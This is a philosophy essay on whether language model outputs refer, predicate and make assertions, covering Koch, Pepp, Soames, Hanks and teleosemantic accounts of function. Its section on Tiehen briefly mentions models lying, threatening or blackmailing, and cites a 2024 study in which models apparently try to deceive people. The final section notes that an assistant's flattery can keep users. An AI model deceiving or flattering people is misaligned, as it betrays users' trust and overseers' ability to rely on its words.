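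In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), Koch assumes that language models have no mental states and argues that their words can refer without the intention Kripke requires. That requirement is meant to exclude people like the owner of the aardvark, who take a name and put it to a new use. A human speaker can choose to do this, so something has to connect his use of the name to the earlier one, and his intention when he learns the name does so. After that, Koch thinks, it is enough that the speaker does not decide to use the name differently. In a model, the design makes the connection, because developers build these systems to use words as the people who wrote the training text used them.

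In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), Mitchell Green objects that this is needlessly controversial, since models learn and process words very differently from people. Koch answers, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, that he was describing what developers build models to do, and that developers can achieve it by any mechanism. Green suggests instead that speakers use a language's words with their usual meanings if they produce sentences in a way that is sensitive to grammar, even if they don't understand the words. Models are sensitive to grammar, so their words have their usual meanings too. Koch replies that even this takes an intention to speak the language, because a cough that happens to sound like "go" is not the word "go". But the cough isn't produced in a way that is sensitive to grammar, so Green's condition already excludes it.

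A better objection to Koch is that a model's design does not guarantee, as his argument requires, that it will keep to the established use of a name. If a user asks an assistant to name her hamster, it might suggest "Napoleon" and then use the name to refer to the hamster. Like the aardvark's owner, models give an old name a new use whenever the conversation calls for it. Koch could answer that they keep to the established use by default, and that the user's request explains the exception. This seems right, but then what the word refers to depends on the conversation as well as the design.

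Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, drops the requirement of an intention altogether. As Millière and Buckner describe her argument, people sometimes refer involuntarily, and children can use names competently, so mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a name. The involuntary cases alone may not prove this. A man who mutters "Feynman" in his sleep has arguably mentioned Feynman, but Koch can point out that the man learned the name while awake. Children are stronger evidence, because they seem to pick up names before they could intend anything about how other people use them.

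In a separate talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes meaning that comes from the speaker's beliefs and intentions from meaning that comes from the language the speaker uses. Human speech has both kinds, while a language model's output has only the second. She regards this as a real difference but not as a reason to call the output's meaning illusory.

### Names that a model makes up

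Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, compare a language model with a photocopier, which produces meaningful pages without intending anything. They start with simple programs that choose each word based on a fixed number of the words before it. If that number is a thousand, the program copies out passages from its training text, and the copies mean what the originals meant. If it is zero, the program draws single words at random, and the result is almost always gibberish. But each word is still a copy of a word that somebody used, and keeps its meaning.

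On this view a model's words have derived meanings, as a library book's do. The view has trouble explaining names that a model introduces itself. Suppose someone asks an assistant to draw a castle out of keyboard characters, and it labels the left-hand tower "Morwen" and says that Morwen is taller than the gatehouse. "Morwen" appears to refer to that tower, yet nobody had used the name for it before, so the model had no earlier use to copy. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They respond by allowing that models may have intentions, on a theory that credits a system with attitudes if doing so best explains its behaviour. Pepp suggests a more basic ability, that of having a particular thing in mind without any beliefs or intentions about it, which a model might achieve in processing its own drawing.

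A more deflationary reply is also available: once the user says "make Morwen wider", her intention can fix the reference. This covers many invented names, but not all. An assistant working alone on a program may name a component and refer to it hundreds of times before anyone reads the code. One could trace these names to the developers' general purposes, or to how the computer looks up the component when the program runs. Still, invented names are the best evidence in this debate that some of a model's words depend on states of the model itself.

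### The case for meaninglessness

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree with externalists that a speaker can refer to something without knowing what fixes the reference. But they argue that an output has a literal meaning only if the system that produced it had certain intentions, and that language models cannot have these intentions. On their view, the outputs only seem meaningful because readers treat them as if a competent speaker had written them. They call what readers supply "ersatz meaning", and they accept that readers can learn a great deal by treating the outputs this way.

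Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". In fact it is a baseball bat, as everyone else can see. Most people would judge that what she said was false, so her intention seems to have settled what "bat" meant, even though her listeners would have understood her differently. They then extend the argument to words that are not ambiguous in this way. Any string of marks could mean anything in some possible language, and "boot" is footwear in Canada and part of a car in Britain, so a speaker must somehow pick out one set of conventions. They stress that this need not involve conscious thought. An implicit intention is enough, which they take to be a connection between a person's internal representations and what she says.

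The case of Sita shows that intentions sometimes decide between meanings, but not that meaning requires an intention. If nothing settles which bat a model's sentence is about, the sentence might be ambiguous, like a road sign that drivers can read in two ways, but many sentences have no such ambiguity. Mandelkern and Linzen add that the surrounding text usually settles the meaning. If a model writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi", the sentences around it will normally make clear whether the kiwi is a fruit or a bird.

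A departure board also casts doubt on the premise. When software announces that the 9.15 is running ten minutes late, nobody intended that announcement, but passengers who miss the train can rightly complain that it was false. If an intention is necessary here, it is the railway's general intention that the board should use ordinary English. Developers have a similar intention for their models, so even if an intention is necessary, it may not have to be the model's.

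Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but with very different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing could end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to what sentences mean. But this is another Twin Earth case, and an externalist will say the two models' words mean different things because they come from different communities.

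Their second premise relies on how models process text. Software turns each token into a number, and "bat" gets the same number whichever bat the writer meant, so they infer that the network can't tell which one was meant. The same kind of network can also learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and it has no way of knowing that its numbers stand for words.

The point about "bat" holds only at the first step, before the network takes the surrounding tokens into account. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research that found the earlier model BERT's representations of an ambiguous word clustered by sense. The argument from proteins would also count against brains, since neurons work in much the same way whether they handle speech or vision. The relevant question is what a particular network has learned to represent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account of implicit attitudes makes this an empirical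 question, because it requires only internal units that correspond to things and help produce the output.

Their more specific objection concerns names. Millions of men are called Muhammad, and a model starts with one representation of the name. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is its dominant source, then on Cappelen and Dever's theory the model would refer to the boxer even while telling another Muhammad his credit score. The objection would work if only information from training counted. But Lucie's case already requires the theory to cover the data the system is processing, and the dominant source in that conversation is the man asking about his credit.

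So neither premise is secure, but it does not follow that models have communicative intentions. A network that represents the two senses of "bat" differently has some of what it would need to mean one rather than the other. Whether it also has anything that deserves to be called an intention is a question about its mind.

### What reference shows about belief

If the externalists are right, the words in a model's sentence about the Museum of Modern Art refer to the museum and to 53rd Street. This would remove one argument against the model having beliefs about the museum, namely that nothing connects its words to it.

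But it does not supply an argument in favour. The theories on which machines refer most easily require very little of them. Koch assumes that models have no mental states, and Pepp requires only repetition. If they are right, reference is no evidence of belief, since the words on a photocopy refer too. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model whose words referred would need implicit intentions and implicit beliefs about what its words mean. But then we would have to establish that it had those states before we could say that its words referred, so reference could not be our evidence for them. Invented names might be an exception, if they cannot be explained without appeal to the model's own states.

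Lederman and Mahowald's random-word program might print "museum elm Tuesday Peano", and every word would keep its ordinary reference. But nobody could believe or disbelieve the output, because the words would not form a claim about anything.

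## Predication: from naming things to saying something about them

Predication adds to naming by attributing a property to the thing named. Suppose a clerk has written "Lucie" in the name box on a bank's form but hasn't yet decided whether to tick the box marked "High risk". The form names a woman and a property of borrowers, but it doesn't attribute the property to her, so it would contain no mistake even if she had repaid every loan she ever took out. The sentence "Lucie is high risk" would be false in that case, because it does attribute the property to her.

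Adding a third name does not help. If the clerk writes "Lucie, high risk, having", where "having" names the relation between people and their properties, he has listed three things but still made no claim. Philosophers call this the problem of the unity of the proposition. In *Propositions as Cognitive Event Types*, Scott Soames argues that the real difficulty is explaining how a proposition represents the world as being one way and not another. He thinks neither Frege nor Bertrand Russell solved it.

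### Propositions as types of act

On the traditional picture, a proposition is an abstract object that represents the world on its own, and Inga represents the museum as being on 53rd Street by standing in some relation to that object. Reiland (2019), in *Predication and the Frege-Geach Problem*, sets out two objections, that this picture does not explain how people could have access to abstract objects or why such an object would be about anything. Soames and Peter Hanks therefore reverse the order of explanation, holding that people represent things as being certain ways and that propositions get their content from what people do.

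For Soames, the proposition that the museum is on 53rd Street is a type of event in which someone predicates being on 53rd Street of the museum. A type of event can have many instances, as a waltz has many performances, so Inga and a French speaker can share a proposition by doing the same thing. In every possible instance someone represents the museum as being on 53rd Street, and nothing else is represented in all of them. The proposition is therefore true if the museum is there and false if it is not. The clerk's list has no truth conditions because writing a list is not an act of predication.

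The act theory suits Cappelen and Dever's purposes because it turns a question about abstract objects into one about what a system does, so we can ask whether a machine does it too.

Soames treats predication as basic and gives examples instead of defining it in simpler terms. People predicate when they see a poster as red, judge that it is red, or close their eyes and picture it as red. Someone who sees the duck-rabbit drawing first as a duck and then as a rabbit predicates a different property of the lines each time. Most of this happens automatically and unconsciously, and Soames does not require predication to be intentional. So a system without intentions might still predicate, although Soames always describes predication as something an agent does.

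Hanks compares the act of predicating a property of a thing to sorting it. Someone sorting marbles by colour makes a mistake if they put a blue one in the red pile, and someone who predicates redness of a blue marble makes a similar mistake. Cappelen and Dever's chapter on predication uses the example of a wasp trained to fly towards the smell of TNT. The wasp sorts what it smells without having words for the categories.

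Scientists have done something very like this. Olson and Rains (2014), in *Use of a Parasitic Wasp as a Biosensor*, used sugar to train wasps to respond to methyl benzoate, the chemical that gives cocaine its smell. The wasps could recognise it at a hundredth of the training concentration, and even when green tea covered it completely. Handlers have used honeybees to detect explosives. *Scent Goes Digital* (2026), a review of insect smell and technology, reports that they can train the bees in a day or two by adding traces of the odour to the feeder.

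It is less clear when a wasp has made a mistake. Snapdragons, like cocaine, give off methyl benzoate. If a customs office's wasp flies to some snapdragons, it has found the smell that used to come with sugar, but it has misled the officers, who wanted cocaine. The wasp's movements do not settle whether it was sorting by smell and succeeded or sorting by drug and failed. Similarly, somebody who leaves one blue marble in a pile of red ones may have been sorting by size and made no mistakes. What counts as a mistake depends on what the sorting is for, so it is natural to explain predication by its function.

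### The TF-Hypothesis

Cappelen and Dever separate three questions about predication: which syntax expresses it, which mental act it is, and what makes that act predication.

The syntax of predication varies. English speakers usually join a subject to a predicate with "is", Russian speakers normally leave the verb out, and SmartCredit shows a label beside a customer's file. We can't learn from these forms what happens inside the speaker or the machine. Even if a neuroscientist one day found the event that occurs in the brain whenever a person predicates something, she would still have to explain why that event counts as predication when a twitch of the eyelid does not.

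The TF-Hypothesis explains only what makes an act predication. An act is predication because its function is to give rise to judgements that guide action. Whatever in Inga brings together the museum and 53rd Street is predication because its function is to produce a judgement, in this case one that sends her to 53rd Street and not to 42nd. Since the hypothesis does not specify any mechanism, such as neurons, it can apply to both brains and neural networks, which Mścisławski counts as a great advantage.

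A thing can have a function without carrying it out, as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood. So predication does not have to end in a judgement. If it occurs to Inga that the museum is on 42nd Street and she dismisses the idea at once, she has predicated being on 42nd Street of the museum without judging that it is there.

Cappelen and Dever explained "high risk" by a history of training, and "Lucie" by the source of the information in her file. They use neither theory here, I think for good reason. A chain of uses passes on a connection between a word and a thing, but predication is not another thing for a word to stand for. Introducing a name for it would only add that name to the clerk's list. A community also couldn't have begun to predicate by pointing at an example and agreeing to call it predication, because agreeing already requires predication. The mental-file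 theory has a similar limit. It explains which person a file is about, whereas predication is something a person does with the file.

### The argument that machines predicate

One can set out the case for machine predication in five steps:

1. Some AI systems perform an act that brings together a thing and a property, such as Lucie and being high risk.
2. An act that brings together a thing and a property is predication if its function is to give rise to judgements that guide action.
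3. The acts of AI systems can have functions, which they get from design, training or use.
4. Some of the acts in step 1 have the function of giving rise to judgements that guide action.
5. So some AI systems predicate.

SmartCredit takes in Lucie's file, calculates a score of 550, compares it with a cut-off, and shows "high risk" beside her name. The best candidate for the act of predication is the comparison, because that is where SmartCredit groups Lucie with some borrowers and separates her from others. The display then expresses the result. The bank bought the program so that its staff would know whom to lend to. The comparison's function is therefore to produce judgements about applicants, and those judgements guide the bank's lending.

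The act of predication is harder to find in a language model. Suppose an assistant tells a tourist, "The Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street". The act might be an event inside the network, before any word appears, that makes "53" likely. It might be the calculation of probabilities when the street number is due, or the software's selection of a token. Or it might be the whole process that produces the sentence.

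These candidates have different implications when the software happens to sample "54" instead of "53", so that the tourist reads the wrong street. If the act of predication is the choice of token, or the whole process, the system has predicated being on 54th Street of the museum. If it is the earlier event inside the network, the system predicated being on 53rd Street and then produced the wrong word, as a person does in a slip of the tongue.

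The analogy with a slip seems right to me when the rest of the answer fits 53rd Street, for example when the assistant goes on to recommend the nearest station. But a model's earlier output becomes part of its input. If the next paragraph gives directions to 54th Street, the error has become part of whatever guides the system and is no longer much like a slip. The act may not be the same kind of event in every case.

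### Testing the premises

Externalists have a good case that the names in an output refer, but step 1 also requires the system to apply a property to a thing. A classifier does this in an obvious way. In a language model's output, the sentence applies the property, but its words do not always settle which property applies to which thing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of a sentence saying that Frank hit the boy with the briefcase, in which either Frank or the boy may have been holding the briefcase. They hold that the speaker's intention determines which is meant, as with Sita's bat.

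If a model writes this sentence in a story and goes on to describe the dent that the boy's head left in the leather, something in the system connected the briefcase with Frank, whether or not we call it an intention. If the story could have continued either way, perhaps nothing in the system had settled the matter when the model wrote the sentence.

Another worry is that transformers work with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, whereas older AI programs manipulated discrete symbols, as Arai and Tsugawa (2024) describe in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* The network need not contain separate items for the museum and the street, or an identifiable moment when they join. This makes the act of predication hard to find but does not show that it is absent, because nobody has found such items in the human brain either. The TF-Hypothesis helps here because it identifies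 the act by what it is for, not by its parts.

Step 2 is the TF-Hypothesis, and it may be circular. Soames says that to judge that something is red is to predicate redness of it while endorsing the predication. If predication is whatever has the function of producing judgements, each notion depends on the other. This need not refute the hypothesis, since we also explain locks by keys and keys by locks. But anyone who doubts that machines make judgements will doubt that they predicate, for the same reason, until someone explains one notion without relying on the other.

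Imagination is also a problem for the hypothesis. According to Soames, an animator who pictures a red elephant predicates redness of it, and nothing has gone wrong if she never judges that any elephant is red. Defenders of the hypothesis should say that the function belongs to the kind of act, not to each instance of it. Teeth are for chewing, even when someone uses them to pull the cap off a pen. On this reply, people first have the ability to predicate because it produces judgements, and they can then use it for fiction and supposing.

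The hypothesis may also count too many things as predicating. A smoke detector's control panel might show "Kitchen: smoke". The panel brings together a place and a condition, and its makers designed it to produce a judgement that will get people out of the house, so by the hypothesis it predicates. I think Cappelen and Dever can accept this, because the panel's message seems false when there is no smoke. But if a smoke detector can predicate, predication alone is no evidence of a mind.

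Toasters are a familiar example of the idea in step 3 that people can give functions to machines. It is much less clear what function an act inside a language model has, because engineers train the network first to predict text and later to please people. The function can also change while the words stay the same, as it would if the bank retrained SmartCredit to find the customers who will earn it the most in late fees but kept the old label on the screen. If the hypothesis is right, the bank's staff could then misunderstand every verdict without noticing.

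### The belief gap

Inga's act of predication and the resulting judgement both occur in Inga. SmartCredit's act occurs in a program, and many critics hold that programs do not make judgements. If they are right, and if the judgement has to belong to whatever does the predicating, SmartCredit does not predicate. Its verdict is then no more a statement about Lucie than the clerk's unfinished form is. The same would hold for the assistant's sentence about the museum. This problem, the belief gap, threatens step 4 of the argument.

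Cappelen and Dever cannot ignore this, because in the same book they treat it as plausible that the AI systems of the time had no beliefs. To keep both claims, they need to locate the judgement outside the program or loosen what counts as a judgement.

The obvious candidate for making the judgement is the bank's loan officer. She reads "high risk", judges that Lucie is high risk and turns her down. The TF-Hypothesis, as worded, does not require the judgement to occur in the same system as the act, and SmartCredit's designers certainly meant it to influence people like the loan officer. This way of closing the gap also fits Cappelen and Dever's decision to rely on the interpreter's knowledge when they choose a theory of content, and it does not attribute to the program any state that a sceptic would deny it has.

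However, if the loan officer supplies the judgement, she may supply the predication as well. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a model's outputs, which are strings of tokens, from propositions, which can be true or false. On its account, a sentence is not a statement about the world until something determines its content. One could add that a reader does this when she understands the string as English. The program would then resemble a printer that produces cards reading "Lucie" and "high risk" in a useful order, and the reader would supply the claim that Lucie is high risk.

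I don't find this objection convincing for SmartCredit. It is reasonable to say that the program sorts the borrowers and the loan officer judges, because the program has already put Lucie with the high-risk borrowers by the time the officer finds out. If the verdict is wrong, an investigator would look for the error in the program or its data, not in the officer's reading.

Automation raises a better objection. Suppose the bank replaces the loan officer with software that sends a rejection letter whenever SmartCredit shows "high risk", so that nobody reads the verdicts any more. It would be strange if SmartCredit stopped predicating on the day the officer left, when its own workings had not changed. Defenders could reply that its verdicts are still for producing judgements even though they no longer produce them, just as a stopped heart is still for pumping blood. That might work for the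 current version, but if the bank builds the next one for the automated process from the start, its verdicts would never have been meant to produce human judgements.

A language model working on a long programming task may write hundreds of notes to itself, such as "the test fails because the date is in the wrong format", and then act on them by changing the date. Nobody else may ever read them. These notes seem to make claims if anything a model writes does, since they could be wrong about why the test fails. The user's judgements cannot explain how they make claims, unless we count the user's very general purpose in setting the model to work.

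The alternative is to find the judgement in the model. Soames's account of judging in *Reply to Peter Hanks and Ray Buchanan* (2015) makes this look possible. On this account, to judge that something is red is to predicate redness of it in a way that makes the predication a basis for possible action. One forms or strengthens dispositions to treat it, in thought and behaviour, as one's attitudes to red things would lead one to. To believe that it is red is to be disposed to judge that it is.

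SmartCredit has very little of this. It displays its verdict on Lucie, and nothing else it does depends on the result. If she applies again tomorrow, it will start again from the data. A larger system that used the verdict to raise her interest rate, refuse her an overdraft and send her cases to a special department would come closer, because it would treat her in many connected ways like others it has put in the same group.

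An assistant that has given the museum's address usually uses it in other ways too, for example by naming the nearest station, estimating the walk from Times Square, or correcting the tourist if he later writes that the museum is on 42nd Street. In the programming case, the note about the date leads to a change in the code. If dispositions like these were enough, models would make judgements, and step 4 would hold without any contribution from the user. But other accounts of belief require more than dispositions, and we need experiments to find out how stable a model's dispositions are. Soames's account of judgement therefore shows only that models could make judgements.

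If closing it this way means we must know that a model judges before we can say that it predicates, we cannot use its predication as evidence that it judges. Some people are sure that an assistant's sentence about the museum can be false, and so that the sentence attributes a location to the museum. If they also accept that whatever predicates must make judgements, they will conclude that the assistant makes them. A sceptic who starts from the absence of judgements will conclude that the assistant never said anything about the museum. We can't use the TF-Hypothesis to decide which starting point is better. If the user's judgements are enough for predication, neither conclusion follows.

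The judgement might also belong to the person and the machine together. A loan officer who has worked with SmartCredit for ten years may no longer form a separate opinion about applicants. She refuses Lucie's loan, and if someone asks her why, she looks at the screen. On a view like Clark and Chalmers's, the verdict on the screen might be part of her own judgement that Lucie is high risk, just as Otto's notebook entry is part of his belief about the museum.

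This works better than the first proposal for the officer who has stopped thinking. But it applies only to people who rely heavily on the machine, which excludes a tourist who asks an assistant one question. It also attributes the judgement to the officer, or to the officer and SmartCredit together, so SmartCredit predicates only in the sense that a hand writes a letter. And it does not cover cases where no person is involved, such as the rejection letters and the programming notes.

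Another response is to drop judgements from the hypothesis and say that predication is for guiding action. This would close the gap, because SmartCredit's verdicts guide the letter-writing software and a model's notes guide its next step. But the metal strip in an old thermostat is there to bend when the room is cold and turn on the heating, so it would be hard to deny that the strip predicates coldness of the room. Cappelen and Dever need judgements in the hypothesis to keep predication from being this widespread.

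I think the loan officer's judgements are enough for SmartCredit as the bank first used it, but a language model working alone would have to make the judgements itself. So the argument succeeds for the systems the book was mainly about with hardly any assumptions about their minds, but for today's assistants it depends on the disputed question of whether they have beliefs.

### Does predicating already take a stand?

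So far we have treated predication and judgement as separate, as Soames does, but Hanks denies that they are. On his view, anyone who predicates being on 53rd Street of the museum is already committed to its being there, so the simplest act with a truth value is a kind of judgement.

Hanks's argument relies on the comparison with sorting. If I put a blue marble in the red pile, I have made a mistake only if I was taking a stand on where it belonged, not if I was just moving marbles about. Similarly, he says, an act that represents a blue marble as red can be inaccurate only if the person took a stand on its colour. In *Varieties of Cancellation*, a talk at the Collège de France, he concludes that it makes no sense for a content to be neutral and yet true or false.

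Soames replies that representing something inaccurately is not always a mistake. Someone who closes her eyes and pictures a white wall as red represents it inaccurately without making a mistake. Only attitudes that aim at truth, such as judgement and belief, can be mistaken, because their function is to guide people through the world. He accepts that people seldom, if ever, predicate without also judging, doubting, imagining or doing something else with the same content. For him, pure predication is what these acts have in common, just as driving to work and walking to work are both ways of travelling there.

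Questions also count against Hanks. A tourist who asks "Is the museum on 53rd Street?" connects the museum with the street in a way that determines what would make an answer right, without taking a stand. Hanks treats asking as a different way of combining a thing with a property. But then he allows that people can combine the two neutrally, so neutral combination cannot be incoherent in general. He would have to show that the combination found in statements is special.

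The best-known difficulty for Hanks's account is that people use declarative sentences inside longer ones without asserting them. Someone who says "Either the museum is on 53rd Street or I am lost" has not judged that it is on 53rd Street. Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem. Hanks (2019), in *On Cancellation*, answers that the speaker does predicate, but in a context that cancels the usual commitment. An actor on stage is in such a context too. Even if he sincerely believes his lines, he cannot assert them without stepping out of the play.

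Reiland presents Hanks with a dilemma. If cancellation removes the predication, no content remains. If it removes only the commitment, then the content never needed the commitment. Hanks replies that cancellation removes nothing, and that the actor does more than somebody who simply predicates. Reiland finds this hard to believe about "It is not true that the museum is on 53rd Street", because the speaker would then be judging that the museum is there while denying it. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* asks why, if the actor's context adds something that cancels the commitment, we shouldn't say instead that an ordinary speaker's context adds the commitment.

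Reiland keeps Hanks's idea that predication involves commitment, but holds that people can also grasp a proposition by thinking about it, without judging it. Ghalbi (2023), in *Grasping a Proposition and Cancellation*, objects that non-committal ways of representing things remain a problem as long as predication involves commitment.

I think Soames has the stronger case, and the TF-Hypothesis fits his view more easily, because an act can hardly have the function of producing judgements if it is already a judgement. But which of them is right matters less for machines than one might expect. If Hanks is right, a model that predicates has thereby taken a stand, so the belief gap cannot lie between predicating and taking a stand. A sceptic will then deny that the model predicates.

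The kind of judgement Hanks needs is also minimal. As Reiland points out, someone who guesses that the museum is on 53rd Street takes a stand in the required sense, although we would not normally say that she has judged the matter. It is easier to believe that a model guesses than that it weighs evidence and reaches a verdict, so if models take stands only in this sense, that would not show that they believe what they say.

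Soames and Hanks can both account for an assistant that writes "The Museum of Modern Art is on 42nd Street" as a line for a lost tourist in a story. For Soames, the model may predicate without endorsing, while for Hanks, the request for fiction creates a context that cancels the commitment predication usually carries. A base model is a harder case because it has learned to continue any kind of text, from guidebooks to novels. All of its output may be like an actor's lines, and perhaps only later training as an assistant enables it to make assertions of its own.

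### Theories of assertion

A person can judge silently, but asserting means taking a stand in public. Philosophers disagree about what asserting involves, and whether machines can do it depends heavily on which of them is right.

Some philosophers explain assertion by the speaker's intentions towards an audience. Others think that to assert something is to express a belief in it. Williamson explains assertion by the rule that one must assert only what one knows, much as the rules of chess explain what a bishop is. Soames says that to assert a proposition is to commit oneself, by uttering something, to treating that proposition as something one knows. Robert Brandom also emphasises commitment, and explains meaning by the norms under which people draw inferences and hold one another to what they have said. Arai and Tsugawa think Brandom's approach suits language models because it does not require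 us to decide first whether they have intentions. But it is not obvious that a model can be held to what it has said.

Butlin and Viebahn (2023) make this difficulty precise in *AI Assertion*. They argue that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and that the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. The second requirement follows from their view that assertion is a social practice with norms. A language model straight out of pretraining does not meet the first requirement, because its outputs do not have the function of describing anything, but further training for accuracy can plausibly give them that function. It is harder to see how a tourist could sanction an assistant that sends him to the wrong street. He can register disapproval with a button, and the company may later use this to adjust the weights, but this seems closer to repairing a machine than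 to holding a speaker responsible.

If their requirement is right, it applies to assertion, not belief. A castaway whom nobody can reward or punish still has beliefs about where the fresh water is and predicates things of it. The requirement to describe is closer to the TF-Hypothesis, because under both, whether an output says anything about the world depends on function.

Cappelen and Dever sketch how one might adapt theories of assertion and commitment to AI systems, but they do not choose between them, and Cappelen himself doubts that assertion is a useful category. Leaving the choice open seems sensible for their purposes, because if the TF-Hypothesis is right, a verdict on Lucie can be true or false without anyone having decided whether SmartCredit asserted it. But this does not address whether anyone will answer for the verdict if it is wrong, which may be what Lucie cares about most.

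In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) think we should take seriously the claim that chatbots make assertions, but they also find the objections to it weighty. One way to accommodate both is to say that chatbots make proto-assertions, which resemble assertions in some respects but demand less of the speaker.

### Speech acts and theory of mind

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), Tiehen argues that language models cannot assert anything, even if they have beliefs and intentions. On the analysis he starts from, inspired by P. F. Strawson, a speaker asserts that it is raining if she utters a sentence that conventionally means this, intends to cause a belief in her listener, and intends the listener to form that belief by recognising the first intention. This requires thoughts about beliefs and intentions, which Tiehen argues language models cannot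 have.

His reason concerns causation. According to church records from Murcia, Spain, between 1600 and 1836 a day was 71% more likely to be rainy if the church had held prayers for rain within the past month. This is probably because droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain, but the correlation alone fits equally well with the hypothesis that prayer causes rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl holds that nobody can infer causes from correlations without some causal assumptions, and that standard neural networks start with none. Tiehen adds the widely held view that people understand one another by means of a theory in which beliefs and desires cause actions. A model that does not understand causation could not have this theory, and so could have no concept of belief.

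The argument runs into trouble when it applies Pearl's result to language models. That result concerns a learner that sees only how often things occur together. A model's training text also contains people's conclusions about causes and the results of their experiments, including the study of the prayers in Murcia. A child who reads that smoking causes cancer has learned something about causes without running a trial. Tiehen could answer that the child already understands the word "causes" and the model does not. But then the point about correlations would not be enough, and he would need a separate argument that text cannot teach the concept. Later training further weakens the premise that models learn only from correlations. When a model writes code, runs it, reads the error and changes one line, it is acting and seeing the results, which is the kind of evidence that Pearl says correlations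 cannot replace.

Tiehen also has to explain why models do well on tests of understanding other minds. In one comparison he cites, GPT-4, a model from 2023, correctly answered 93% of questions involving six nested mental states, while human adults managed 82%. An example with three nested states is what one person knows that another believes that a third wants. He suggests that models learn how the words "belief" and "want" go together in text, which they can read directly, while people have to infer mental states they cannot see.

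Tiehen supports this by predicting that a model that understood minds would use the ability everywhere, lying, pleading and threatening to get what it wanted. He found little sign that models do. That seems weak evidence to me, because companies train assistants to be helpful and honest, and a receptionist who never threatens anyone may understand people perfectly well. Tiehen also grants that regular deception or blackmail by models would be far more compelling evidence against him than any test score. He mentions a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues in which, at face value, models try to deceive people.

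He acknowledges other ways to escape his conclusion. If asserting is expressing a belief, and one can express a belief without having the concept of belief, then his argument does not rule out assertion by models. Whichever theory one accepts, it does not rule out predication. Soames notes that a creature can predicate properties of things without being able to think about propositions, let alone minds. Predicating being on 53rd Street of the museum requires a museum, a street and an act that connects them, and need not involve the tourist's state of mind.

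## Where a machine's functions come from

The TF-Hypothesis makes predication depend on what an act is for, so it needs an account of how anything inside a machine gets a function. Hearts got their function from evolution and toasters from their manufacturers. Something like both applies to a language model, since people designed it for a purpose and training set its weights by keeping whatever improved its score.

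### Teleosemantics

Teleosemantics explains content in terms of function. Cappelen and Dever introduce it with cats, which have whiskers because whiskers helped earlier cats get through tight spaces. On a teleosemantic view, cats can likewise represent birds because earlier cats with this ability caught more birds and left more kittens.

Function explains how a mental state can be wrong. Suppose a fly triggers a certain state in a frog's brain, and occasionally a bee does too. Millière and Buckner point out that if the state were about whatever causes it, it would be about flies-or-bees, and the frog could never mistake a bee for a fly. If the state's function is to detect flies, it is wrong when a bee triggers it.

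Teleosemanticists disagree about the details. Ruth Millikan emphasises what an animal does with a state, while Karen Neander emphasises what the state is supposed to respond to. David Papineau starts with whole beliefs and desires rather than the concepts that make them up. Nicholas Shea holds that learning, as well as evolution, can supply functions, which makes his version the easiest to apply to a network. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Shea counts the outcome of a behaviour as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition to behave that way.

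Swampman, Davidson's accidental copy of a human being, is a problem for all these theories because he has no history to give him functions. Ordinary language models avoid the problem because they have a training history, which copies of their weights inherit. But engineers set a network's weights at random before training, and by an extremely unlikely coincidence they could exactly match those of a finished assistant. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay on the website nonsite.org, concludes that such a model would not be telling anyone truths, although it would give tourists the same directions as its trained counterpart. If so, examining a model's weights or behaviour cannot by itself show that the model has functions or, if believing requires functions, that it has beliefs.

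If all the small dark flying things in a frog's pond are flies, natural selection would have favoured the same frogs whether their state was for detecting flies or for detecting small dark flying things. Jerry Fodor concluded that function leaves content indeterminate. Trained networks have the same problem. Writers who name the museum's street nearly always name the right one, so training would have strengthened a network state that makes "53" likely whether it was for tracking where the museum is or for tracking what people write about it.

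One way to break the tie is to ask which fact explains the benefit. Frogs benefited from the state because flies, unlike specks of mud, are nourishing. This is roughly Millikan's answer, while Neander says the state is about small, dark, moving things, because those are what the frog's visual system can pick out.

### Designers, survival and joint purposes

Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources for a machine's functions without choosing between them: its designers' intentions, whatever promotes something like its own survival, and the purpose of the people and the machine taken together.

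If the designers' intentions count, the function of the museum sentence is to tell users where the museum is, because the company set out to build an assistant that answers accurately. The sentence is then an error if the museum is not on 53rd Street, whatever the training text contained. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a view of this kind. A thermostat's display of 70.3 degrees can be true even though the thermostat intends nothing, because its makers designed it to state the temperature. The essay argues that a language model's sentences are true or false for the same reason, provided that the designers' intentions succeed. Without that condition, designers could give a device a function just by intending it to have one. A dowsing rod carved to point to underground water would then make a claim about water whenever it twitched.

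But an assistant's designers may want different things. The engineers may want accurate answers while the sales department wants customers to come back tomorrow. The TF-Hypothesis also concerns an act inside the system, and no engineer intended the particular event that makes "53" likely. Defenders can say that parts get their functions from what they contribute to the whole. That seems right, but then the designers supply only the general purpose, and the network's training determines which events serve it.

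For the survival option, Cappelen and Dever suggest treating AI systems more like the wasps that learn to find explosives. An assistant stays in existence because people keep using it and the company keeps running it. The frog's state also helps the frog survive, but it does so by helping the frog catch flies, so nobody concludes that the state is about survival. Similarly, the assistant's directions keep users mostly because the museum is where the sentence places it, so a wrong address is an error even if it doesn't drive users away. However, this makes truth matter only for outputs that keep users by being true, and flattery can keep users without being true.

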